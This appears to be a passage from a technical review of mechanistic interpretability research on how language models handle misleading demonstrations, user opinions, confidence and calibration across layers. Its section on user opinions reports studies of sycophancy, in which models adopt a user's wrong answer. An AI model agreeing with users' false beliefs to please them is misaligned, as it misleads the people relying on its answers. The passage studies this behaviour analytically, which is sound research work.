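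Average accuracy also doesn't show how individual answers changed between layers. Out of 100 texts with wrong labels, GPT-J was right on about 48 at layer 16 and about 37 at the final layer, so the late layers must have overturned at least 10 or so correct predictions. But the full model made about 63 errors, and on at least 15 of those, possibly many more, it was already wrong at layer 16. "Knows but says otherwise" therefore describes only some of the errors, and we can't determine how many from the published averages.

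Halawi and colleagues argue that a correct answer from the logit lens is stronger evidence of the model's own preference than one from a probe, because the lens uses the model's unembedding. But lens bias can still produce an apparently correct answer, especially in studies that don't correct for it.

In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B eight examples that described cats and dogs but were all labeled "cat", then tested it on texts describing dogs. The logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" nearly 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, but 0% by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer but fails to pass it on.

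But prompts with a balanced mix of correct labels also gave nearly 100% at layers 9 to 11, then only 49% at the end. Because the test included no cat descriptions, a lens that favored "dog" on every text at layers 9 to 11 would give the same readings there. Liu argues that the comparison controls for bias because both conditions use the same lens and the same target word. That is a good reason to trust the difference between the conditions in later layers, but it doesn't show that the earlier readings depended on the text.

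Liu's patching experiments don't depend on the lens. Copying attention outputs from balanced prompts into the five most effective layers reversed 89% of the drop in the probability of "dog". This shows that attention carries the misleading information, as the fourth premise states. The experiments don't establish whether the model had previously identified the text as being about a dog.

### When following the examples is the task

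A person who plays a game with reversed labels can know that a review is hostile and still correctly answer "Positive". A model that does the same may have learned the prompt's rule. On a task with two labels, a model that normally scores 65% would score 35% if it followed the swap perfectly, because it would reverse each of its usual answers. GPT-J averaged 65.5% with normal labels and 37.4% with swapped ones. The comparison is rough because more than half of the datasets have more than two labels, but it shows that a low score can reflect successful learning.

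Halawi and colleagues tested this relabelling hypothesis by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" in SST-2 with "A" and "B". They argue that if a model learned a new code and ignored what the labels mean, swapped labels should give the same lens readings as meaningless ones. Overthinking appeared with both kinds of label, but the intermediate readings beat chance only with "Positive" and "Negative".

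The meaning of the labels therefore affects the intermediate readings, which rules out the simplest form of the hypothesis. A two-step version remains possible, in which middle layers connect a hostile review with the word "Negative", as they learned to do in pre-training, and late layers then reverse the label to match the prompt's examples. The intermediate reading would look correct to someone who ignored those examples, but it would be unfinished because the label had not yet been reversed.

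Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a task that needs this second step. Their prompts contain sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5 and then ask for 3+3, so the answer that fits the examples is 7. With 16 examples, Gemma 2 9B got 86% of these sums right. The researchers then replaced the outputs of the six attention heads that carry the "+1" with those from a prompt of ordinary sums. After this change, the model went back to ordinary addition every time.

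These heads turn a correct sum into one that is wrong in ordinary arithmetic, much as false induction heads do with labels, but the model can't do the task shown in the prompt without them. Ye and colleagues found heads of the same type in layers 29 to 31 of Llama 2 7B, almost at the end of the model. Removing late heads that follow the examples could therefore make a model more resistant to bad examples but worse at learning from good ones.

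Information about word meanings doesn't always come first, either. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) measured how strongly the examples and the ordinary meaning of the label words each affect the answer in three small models. The two effects were similar in size, so they nearly canceled out when the labels were flipped. The effect of word meaning entered through the late layers, where it competed with the effect of the heads that read the examples. "Truth early, imitation late" can't be a general rule if information about word meanings can also arrive late.

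The ability to adopt a reversed code also seems to depend on model size. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier findings that models as large as GPT-3 can eventually do it, while smaller ones cannot. In a small model, the examples may be strong enough to disturb the usual prediction but too weak to replace it.

Halawi and colleagues also report some overthinking when every example is correct. Stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets across their models. Copied errors can't explain this, and the researchers suggest that the cause is a mismatch between pre-training and the classification tasks. But in the three models in the table, removing the late layers changed average accuracy with correct labels by only −1.5 to +0.5 points, far too little to explain GPT-J's 10-point gain with wrong labels.

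### One wrong example among several

If only one of a prompt's eight examples breaks the rule, a model that follows that example is wrong even judged by the prompt alone. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) built prompts of this kind in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. In one task, a model had to infer a hidden arithmetic operation from solved examples, and in another it had to learn invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". The models performed at chance without examples, so they had to get the right rule from the prompt.

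One wrong example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points across four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, and by as much as 58 points. In the arithmetic task, when the wrong example made Qwen3-4B change a correct answer to a wrong one, the new answer followed the example's operation 81% of the time.

Probes found both operations in the hidden states from the early and middle layers onward. The logit lens showed almost no confidence in either until the late layers, where confidence in both rose together. In the published readings for the last layer, the correct operation had a probability of 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22 with one wrong example, compared with 0.53 and 0 with no wrong examples. The two operations compete while the prediction is forming. These averages don't show a correct prediction that forms early and is later overridden.

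The head removals also suggest that the problem starts in the earlier layers. Jiao and colleagues identified "vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, which attend heavily to one position in the list of examples and change their output sharply if the example there is wrong. They also found "susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, which support the correct operation less when a wrong example is present.

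Removing eight vulnerability heads improved Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy by 11% relative to its accuracy with the wrong example. Removing five susceptible heads improved Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 10%. Removing random heads made every model worse. But in Qwen3-4B, removing either vulnerability or susceptible heads improved accuracy by no more than 2%, so these heads account for little of the problem in that model.

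### User opinions

Instruction-tuned models often agree with a user who states a false belief, a tendency called sycophancy. Two studies looked at whether overthinking explains it. When the user names an answer, neither found the pattern overthinking would produce, in which a lens decodes the right answer from the middle layers and the user's answer from the last ones.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU together with a user's wrong opinion. On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time. In Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the logit lens showed no clear preference among the options in the first ten layers. Around layers 16 to 19, the model began to favor the right answer if the prompt contained no opinion and the user's answer if it did. With the opinion present, the right answer had no strong lead at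 any layer.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as an override of learned knowledge. That description fits a comparison between two prompts, since the model answers many of these questions correctly when the prompt includes no opinion. But within a single run, the lens shows no correct prediction to override.

Copying hidden states between the two kinds of prompt also reduced sycophancy in Llama by 36%. But the copying took place at layer 32, the model's last, so the experiment can't show where the opinion takes effect.

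In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) patched every layer instead. They selected questions that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly when the prompt included the user's opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the logit lens showed probabilities near 25% for all four options up to layer 16. But copying the last position's hidden state from the neutral prompt began to restore the right answer at about layer 12.

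The control swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion. In this control, patching before layer 17 had almost no effect. The model thus seems to take in the user's opinion several layers before it retrieves an answer, and the opinion then seems to influence which answer it retrieves. The lens can't detect the opinion at layer 12 because it isn't yet in a form that the unembedding would turn into an answer.

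Chen, Ying and colleagues also found a few attention heads before layer 17 that carry the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and left accuracy on neutral prompts nearly unchanged. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

The mechanism was different when the user objected without naming an alternative, for example by asking "Are you sure?" Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same in both cases. Using probes, the researchers found the original, correct answer in the outputs of several of the new heads, which they interpret as suppressing it. This is closer to "knows but says otherwise", but the model had already written the correct answer in its first reply, so these heads could have read it from the conversation.

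Agreeing with someone, like following examples, is not always a failure. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a wrong answer much more often when it came from a source that seemed reliable than when it was the user's own belief. Whether the user would see the reply made little difference, which counts against the idea that the models have one answer internally but give another to please the user.

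The models that resisted users' suggestions also tended to resist good evidence. In a test where half of the suggested answers were right, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. In open models, Shapira and colleagues removed a small set of weights that support sycophancy, which also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Ye and colleagues' arithmetic heads present the same trade-off, so "override" is a doubtful name for what may be ordinary use of the prompt.

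### Counting letters

A model can also fail to use information when nothing in the prompt is misleading. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The base Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Instruction-tuned versions and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did little better.

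The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden states to recover the right count. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers, even on words not in their training data. At the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, the probes for Qwen2.5-3B were less accurate, but still far more accurate than the model's own answers. The probes worked whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

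This is good evidence that the count is available, but it doesn't show that the model has an answer and then discards it. The model may never have learned to extract the count as the probe does.

For the late layers, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to follow a probability gap:

gap = probability of the model's final answer − probability of the correct count

The gap grew mainly in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention heads added about 9 points and its MLP another 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the final MLP added about 7.5 points and attention almost nothing. The researchers conclude that these components suppress the correct answer. Patching gives this some support, because restoring the normal output of one attention head in Qwen's final layer consistently lowered the correct count's advantage.

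The lens evidence is weaker than it appears. It comes from about 100 questions, all of which the model got wrong, so the final output must give the wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. Early readings usually spread probability over many tokens, which keeps the gap between the two answers small. The gap can then grow without any suppression of the correct answer if the final layer only makes the model more confident. Suppose "1" has a probability of 0.02 and the correct count, "2", has 0.01 before the final layer, and the output gives them 0.50 and 0.25. The gap grows from 1 to 25 percentage points, even though the correct count becomes more likely, its ratio to the wrong one stays the same, and it never ranked first.

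## How the final layer changes confidence without changing the top token

Halving logits of 4, 2 and 1 gives 2, 1 and 0.5. The order of the three tokens stays the same, but the probability of the top token, "trumpet", falls from about 0.84 to 0.63, and the entropy rises from 0.76 to 1.31 bits. Doubling the logits instead would raise the probability to 0.98.

Multiplying all the logits by a positive number c raises the odds between any two tokens to the power of c. With the original logits, "trumpet" is 7.4 times as likely as "horn". Halving the logits makes it 2.7 times as likely, the square root of 7.4. A ratio above 1 stays above 1 when raised to any positive power, so the top token can't change. Text-generation programs often rescale logits by dividing them by a setting called the temperature. Neurons in a model's final layer can have a similar effect through the normalization just before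 the unembedding.

### Length that the unembedding ignores

A neuron can't shrink the logits just by shortening the hidden state, because normalization would restore its length. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes this for RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean. RMSNorm gives every vector the same length and keeps only its direction. Because the total length is fixed, if a neuron adds length in a direction that doesn't affect the unembedding's output, normalization shrinks the rest of the vector and therefore the logits.

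Suppose the hidden state has three entries, normalization divides it by its length, and the unembedding has these rows:

| Token | Row of the unembedding |
|---|---|
| trumpet | (4, 2, 0) |
| horn | (0, 2.5, 0) |
| piano | (3, −1, 0) |

The third entry of the hidden state affects no logit. A hidden state of (3, 4, 0) has a length of 5, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). The logit of "trumpet" is then 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4, and the other two logits are 2 and 1.

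Now a neuron adds (0, 0, 8.66) to the vector. The length grows to √(9 + 16 + 75) = 10, and the normalized vector is (0.3, 0.4, 0.87). This halves the logits for "trumpet", "horn" and "piano" to 2, 1 and 0.5, even though the neuron's output doesn't directly contribute to any of them.

If the ignored direction holds a share r of the vector's squared length, the logits are √(1 − r) times what they would be without it. In the example, r is 0.75. A neuron can also raise confidence by removing the component in this direction. If the hidden state already contains (0, 0, 8.66), subtracting that vector doubles the logits.

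### Finding entropy neurons in GPT-2

Stolfo and colleagues searched for neurons of this kind in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, where a neuron's output goes straight to the final normalization and unembedding. They compared the length of each neuron's output weights, w, with how unevenly the neuron affects the tokens:

LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens t of cos(w, u(t))

Here u(t) is the token's row in the unembedding, and cos is the cosine similarity. A low variance means the neuron pushes all logits by similar amounts. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so such a neuron should have little direct influence on the probabilities.

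Six neurons stood out for their large output weights and low LogitVar. This is odd because weight decay normally shrinks large weights that don't help the model. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons after finding that raising their activations changed the output's entropy more than raising other neurons' activations did, but the mechanism was unclear.

Stolfo and colleagues found the explanation in the unembedding matrix. Its singular value decomposition splits the 768-dimensional space of hidden states into 768 directions at right angles to each other. Each direction has a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along it. The values dropped sharply to almost zero around the 755th direction, so the last dozen or so directions barely affect any logit. The six entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively to these directions.

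Directions with a singular value of exactly zero would form a null space. Stolfo and colleagues use the term "effective null space" for the directions that barely affect the logits. It is surprising that training left a few directions almost unused, because the unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so every direction could easily carry information about some tokens.

### Total and direct effects

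Writing to the null space doesn't prove that a neuron affects the output through normalization. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured two quantities:

total effect = average of |original loss − loss with the neuron fixed|

direct effect = the same average, with normalization still dividing by its original value

In the three-entry example, removing the neuron but still dividing by 10 leaves the logits at 2, 1 and 0.5, so the direct effect is zero. If the divisor is recomputed after the removal, it falls to 5 and the logits return to 4, 2 and 1. When the next token is "trumpet", the loss then falls from 0.67 to 0.25 bits, a total effect of 0.42 bits.

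The measurements used 25,600 tokens of web text. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases a small fraction of it. Across the whole layer, the neurons with the largest share of their output in the null space also had the largest share of their effect passing through normalization. Because these measurements average absolute values, they show how much a neuron changes the loss but not whether the change is an improvement.

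Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In Llama, fixing these neurons at their average activation changed the output's entropy but rarely its top token.

Multiplying a neuron's weights by the unembedding doesn't reveal this mechanism. Lad and colleagues used that method to count the prediction and suppression neurons that sharpen late predictions. An entropy neuron would look almost inactive in such a count, so the counts don't capture every way that late layers can change confidence.

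### Confidence on repeated text

When a passage appears twice, the model can predict most of the second copy by copying the first, and its confidence rises sharply. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated immediately. Both loss and entropy were much lower during the second copy. Four of the six entropy neurons changed their average activation substantially, and no other type of neuron in the final layer changed as much.

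The researchers then clipped one neuron at a time during the second copy, resetting its activation to its average from the first copy whenever it exceeded that average. Clipping neuron 11.2378 (neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2) lowered the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model less confident. The entropy was already low, however, so the absolute change may be small. Clipping two of the other entropy neurons, 11.584 and 11.2123, slightly raised the entropy, which suggests that they make the model more confident on repeated text.

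Induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns, help activate neuron 11.2378. Stolfo and colleagues disabled the three strongest by forcing them to attend only to the first token of the text, which many heads attend to when they are inactive. Disabling only the strongest head significantly lowered the neuron's activation, while disabling either of the other two alone made little difference. Disabling all three brought the activation close to its level during the first copy. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as preliminary evidence that the heads produce a general signal that repetition has occurred, and that the entropy neurons respond to it.

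The experiment used artificial repetition, but the results were consistent for repeated passages that occur naturally in web text.

### Hedging against confident mistakes

Stolfo and colleagues explain the lower confidence on repeated text as a hedge against the less common cases where copying is wrong. On ordinary web text, neuron 11.2378 slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right and greatly reduced it when the model was confidently wrong. In one example, GPT-2 confidently but wrongly continued "Mes" with "otherapy", and the neuron's activation reduced the resulting spike in loss.

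The trumpet example shows why this can reduce the average loss. Halving the logits raises the loss from 0.25 to 0.67 bits if the next token is "trumpet", but lowers it from 4.57 to 2.83 bits if the next token is "piano". If these were the only two tokens that came next, halving would reduce the average loss if "piano" came next more than about 20% of the time. The original logits give "piano" a probability of only 4%, so halving helps here only if the model is badly overconfident.

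Softening the probabilities raises the loss slightly on confident correct predictions and lowers it much more on confident mistakes, even if the softening is the same for every token. Neuron 11.2378's effect on the loss therefore doesn't show that it detects errors. Detecting errors would require higher activations on wrong predictions than on right ones made with the same confidence. The repeated-text experiment does show that the activation depends on the text, but there it responds to repetition and not necessarily to mistakes.

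### When the top token does change

Entropy neurons usually preserve the top token, but they can change it. One reason is that GPT-2's LayerNorm adds a learned shift after it divides, which adds a fixed amount to each token's logit regardless of the hidden state. An entropy neuron rescales only the part of the logit that comes from the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state contributes 4 to "trumpet" and 1 to "the", and the shift contributes 0 and 2. "Trumpet" leads 4 to 3. If a neuron halves the hidden state's contributions, "the" leads 2.5 to 2.

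GPT-2's fixed amounts favor common tokens, so an entropy neuron that lowers confidence can also make those tokens relatively more likely. Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. *The Direction of Ignorance* traces the effect of these neurons to a single direction in the unembedding that any component can write to.

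RMSNorm has no learned shift, so in a model that uses it, such as Llama, rescaling alone could never change the top token. But the null space is only approximate, so a neuron that writes mostly to it still has a small effect on individual logits, which can change the top token when two tokens are nearly tied.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes when the prompt contradicts what a model has learned. A typical prompt says that Paris is the capital of Italy and then asks the model to complete "Paris is the capital of". The answer can follow the prompt ("Italy"), the model's stored knowledge ("France") or neither. Because induction heads activate entropy neurons, the researchers expected these neurons to limit copying from the prompt.

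They fixed the entropy neurons, about one or two per thousand in the final layer of five models, at their average activation. This changed the source of the answer in 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of the same size. The entropy neurons caused more changes than about 98% or 99% of the random sets in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama 3 8B, and than 91% to 93% of them in the other two models. So the effect is unusual for so few neurons, but very small.

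One prompt included the claim that Google released Mac OS X Panther. Phi-1.5's answer was "Apple", but it changed to "Google" without the model's entropy neurons. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed to the prompt's claim, with the average for random neurons in parentheses.

| Model | From an answer matching neither source | From stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) |
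| Pythia 1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the prompt in favor of stored knowledge. The claim that they inhibit copying has some support. In every model except Pythia and GPT-2, removing the neurons led to more copying even where the model had answered from stored knowledge, though in Llama this happened less often than when random neurons were removed. The evidence that the neurons favor stored knowledge is weak, because in four of the five models the clear increase in copying came from answers that had matched neither the prompt nor stored knowledge. Only Mistral shifted clearly from stored knowledge to the prompt.

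The size of the effect also depends on the value at which the neurons are fixed. Setting them three standard deviations above their average changed the source of 99.5% of Llama 3 8B's answers, compared with 0.5% when they were set to the average. Rescaling alone can't explain this, because Llama has no learned shift. At extreme values, the neurons' small effects on individual logits may become large enough to determine the top token. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the neurons do on ordinary text.

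### Tests that freeze or remove normalization

Components other than neurons can also write to the null space. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested directions in the hidden state of Gemma 2 2B that they found with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. At layer 25, only 0.4% of the dictionary entries had more than a fifth of their weight in the ten directions that have the least effect on the unembedding's output. Three quarters of these entries were active unusually often, on more than a tenth of all tokens.

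Removing the variation along some directions in the unembedding's null space changed entropy much more than removing it along random directions. Removing it along the most influential direction lowered entropy, but much less when the researchers froze the normalization scale. This reproduces the main result for entropy neurons in another model with a different method. Other null-space directions had almost no effect on entropy, so a direction that the unembedding ignores doesn't necessarily regulate confidence. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suggest that some of these other directions may instead carry the signal that makes attention heads focus on the first token.

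Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the mechanism entirely in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They made LayerNorm divide by a fixed average instead of each vector's own standard deviation, changing one point in the network at a time and fine-tuning the model between changes so that it could adapt. GPT-2 models of all four sizes still worked afterward. On web text, GPT-2 Medium's loss was about 1% higher than that of a control model fine-tuned for equally long with LayerNorm intact.

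They then held the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average activations. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. The three-entry example predicts this result. If the hidden state is always divided by 5, adding 8.66 to its third entry leaves the logits at 4, 2 and 1. The finding confirms that the neurons depend on normalization, but it is weaker evidence that their purpose is calibration. Their effect was also much weaker in the fine-tuned control, so fine-tuning itself caused some of the reduction.

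The models without LayerNorm were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy was about 12% lower than in the original model, and calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints 0.019 as 0.0019, but its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues consider the increase too large to come from the disabled entropy neurons alone, and suggest that attention and MLP parts throughout the model also handle inputs of varying size less well. A cleaner test would be to disable only the entropy neurons and measure how much calibration error rises.

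Normalization also limits confidence by fixing the length of the vector, which caps the size of every logit. Without normalization, logits have no such cap. On the Pile, a collection of varied text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model, although the median losses were almost the same. The researchers attribute the higher average to extreme overconfidence on a very small number of sequences, which contained tokens absent from the fine-tuning data, such as control characters.

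### Entropy neurons after post-training

*BaseCal* (2026) reports that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can also cause overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) links this problem to how instruction-tuned models assess their own answers. If entropy neurons regulate confidence, post-training might cause overconfidence by changing them.

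Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for such a change in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each version of a model, they selected the ten neurons with the lowest LogitVar from the quarter of final-layer neurons with the largest output weights. Between 8 and 10 of these were the same before and after post-training. The shared neurons also kept almost the same balance of weight size and LogitVar, with an average difference of about 2% in Llama 2 and less than 1% in the others. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

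The comparison shows that post-training leaves this set of neurons largely in place, but it covers only their output weights, so their effect could still differ. A neuron's contribution to the hidden state is its output weights multiplied by its activation. In the three-entry example, the neuron has output weights of (0, 0, 8.66). It lowers the probability of "trumpet" from 0.84 to 0.63 when its activation is 1 and has no effect when its activation is 0. Post-training could change how strongly earlier layers activate a neuron without changing its output weights. To test whether the neurons have the same effect, one would have to compare their activations on the same text, or hold the neurons' activations fixed in both versions and see whether the gap in confidence shrinks.

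The selection may also have missed some relevant neurons. In Llama 3 8B, a close relative of one of the tested models, Tighidet and colleagues found that neurons that write mostly to the null space tend to have smaller output weights than other neurons. A search restricted to neurons with the largest weights could exclude them.

A post-trained model's confidence also varies greatly with the text it processes. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured a median entropy of 0.03 bits for Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct on its own chat responses and 2.5 bits on web text. The kind of text explains only part of this difference. When five instruction-tuned models processed their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, each had the lowest entropy on its own. The base version of Llama showed almost no such effect. Among instruction-tuned models, the effect was absent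 at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

One cause seems to be surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the token it has just read. If H is the entropy before that token, H′ the entropy after it and S its surprise, then approximately

(H′ − H) / H = a × (S − H) / H + b

A token more surprising than expected therefore raises the entropy of the next prediction, and a less surprising one lowers it. The sensitivity a was similar in the base and instruction-tuned models. On web text, b was close to zero for both models, but in a chat it was strongly negative for the instruction-tuned model, so entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

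Asvin G. and Lindsey then changed the hidden states in the first 40 of the model's 80 layers. Moving them toward the average high-surprise state raised the output's entropy, and moving them toward the average low-surprise state lowered it. Moving them along a direction that tracks entropy itself had only a marginal effect, even though entropy was easy to read from that direction. How the surprise signal reaches the output is still unknown. It may pass through entropy neurons, which could respond differently to the new signals while keeping the same output weights.

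## How well confidence matches accuracy at each layer

Entropy neurons can change a model's confidence while leaving its answers alone, so accuracy and calibration needn't improve at the same layers. Suppose a model answers four-option questions and, to keep things simple, has the same confidence in every answer at a given layer. The ECE is then just the gap between confidence and accuracy, as in these invented readings:

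| Layer | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 26 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 28 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 31 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Layer 20 has a low ECE although its answers are guesses. Layer 26 has an ECE of zero only because confidence happens to equal accuracy there, between underconfidence at layer 24 and overconfidence at layer 28.

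### The confidence correction phase

Joshi and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration at every layer of four open models: Phi-2, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Their main test was MMLU, with about 14,000 questions in four subject groups. Each prompt contains a question and four options, with no solved examples, and ends with "Answer:" so that the next token should be a letter. They applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the end of the prompt after each layer.

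In Phi-2, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until layer 22, then rose and leveled off at about layer 26. ECE rose until about layer 28, then fell over the last three layers while accuracy hardly changed. Diagrams for the science questions show that the model was overconfident when ECE peaked. Joshi and colleagues call the later improvement a confidence correction phase, and they found a similar one in the other three models.

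| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | ECE rises | ECE falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 25–26 | 26–28 | 29–31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral 7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

The separation is clearest in Llama 3, where accuracy leveled off eight layers before the ECE began to rise. In Llama 2, the ECE began to rise while accuracy was still improving.

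The pattern was harder to find on four tests with two options per question. Phi-2's accuracy on these tests kept rising until about layer 28, so better calibration could result from better answers. Its calibration improved steadily on film reviews, without a sharp correction. The model stayed underconfident on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Llama 3 showed the correction phase on COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, but did poorly on most of the other tests.

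Training gives a reason to expect good calibration at the last layer, but no particular reason to expect it earlier. Nakkiran and colleagues derive calibration from the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the model's final output. Probabilities read out at layer 28 could be badly overconfident without increasing the loss, as long as the remaining layers produce good final probabilities.

### Whether the lens produces the overconfidence

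The logit lens may exaggerate confidence in the middle layers. The final normalization gives every hidden state about the same length, and later layers may add components that take up part of that length and that are missing earlier. In the earlier three-entry example, the lens would give "trumpet" a probability of 0.84 before the entropy neuron acts and 0.63 afterward. The token bias that Belrose and colleagues measured is another possible cause.

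*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) provides evidence that the way a layer is read can by itself spoil calibration. It studied tabular models, which predict values in tables of data, and compared the final decoder with decoders made for individual layers. From the middle layers on, the two ranked cases equally well, but the final decoder was much worse at sorting them into classes. For example, a decoder for medical data might rank every sick patient above every healthy one but classify everyone as sick, because it gives every patient a probability of illness above 0.5. The hidden states contained the information needed for good answers, but the final decoder turned it into badly scaled probabilities.

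A tuned lens might remove the overconfidence altogether. An ideal tuned lens would output the average of the final distributions that can follow from a hidden state. If the model's final probabilities were exactly right given the text, this average would be exactly right given the hidden state, so the lens would be perfectly calibrated at every layer. But a real tuned lens is only an affine map trained on general text, so it could still be miscalibrated on exam questions.

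Joshi and colleagues used only the logit lens because, they argue, a trained read-out adds information from outside the model. They contrast their results with those of Wang and Zhang, who trained linear probes on image classifiers in 2024 and found the best calibration in the middle layers. The two studies differ in both architecture and read-out, and either difference could explain the opposite results.

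Whatever the cause, exiting Phi-2 early at layer 28 and using the logit lens would produce overconfident answers. The word "correction" also implies that layers 29 to 31 respond to excess confidence, but the curves would look the same if those layers only finished converting the hidden state into the format the unembedding uses.

### The calibration direction

To test whether confidence can be changed separately from the answer, Joshi and colleagues looked for a direction in Phi-2's residual stream that improves calibration. They took the updates of the last three layers, scaled each to length 1, and averaged them:

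c = ⅓ Σ F(h(l)) / ‖F(h(l))‖, for l = 29, 30, 31

They then added a multiple of this vector to the hidden state:

h′ = h + ηc, with η > 0

Adding the vector at selected layers from 22 upward lowered both the ECE and the maximum calibration error without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from MMLU's humanities questions also worked on the other subject groups and on TruthfulQA. (An appendix describes a different derivation, with linear probes, which leaves some doubt about the exact procedure.)

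The same method gave no consistent improvement in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B, although all three showed the correction phase. Either these models adjust confidence differently, or averaging the last updates is a poor way to find the relevant direction.

The success in Phi-2 also has a simpler possible explanation. The vector contains whatever the last three layers usually add, so adding it at layer 28 makes the hidden state more like the final one, much as the tuned lens does with its learned constant. This could improve the calibration of readings from that layer even if no part of the vector specifically controls confidence.

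The added vector's length alone could also have an effect, as it does with entropy neurons. If the vector is as long as the hidden state, perpendicular to it, and affects all tokens' logits equally, the probability of "trumpet" falls from 0.84 to 0.73. Many unrelated vectors would lower the probability in the same way, and any of them would improve the calibration of an overconfident model.

A comparison with random directions would help distinguish between these possibilities, but Joshi and colleagues don't report one. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) includes this comparison for a different direction, which represents how ambiguous a question is. In some settings, adding that direction improved calibration more than adding most of 20 random directions did, but this result wasn't consistent across datasets and ways of measuring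 confidence.

The other missing comparison is with temperature scaling, which also leaves the top token unchanged. *DiCal* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single temperature, fitted to labeled questions, reduced the ECE of a post-trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU from 10.8% to 1.5%. A fair test of the calibration direction would fit η and a temperature on the same questions and compare them on new ones. If the temperature did equally well, the direction's effect on calibration would not be evidence of a special mechanism.

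### One layer or many

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether calibration depends on directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. The singular values of Phi-2's unembedding drop suddenly over the last 5%. The researchers rebuilt the matrix without its smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of singular values and read the layers again with each truncated version.

Accuracy hardly changed. The expected calibration error (ECE) fluctuated slightly and the maximum calibration error somewhat more, and the changes in the middle layers included both increases and decreases. The researchers conclude that the null space has a supporting role in calibration, which depends on many layers.

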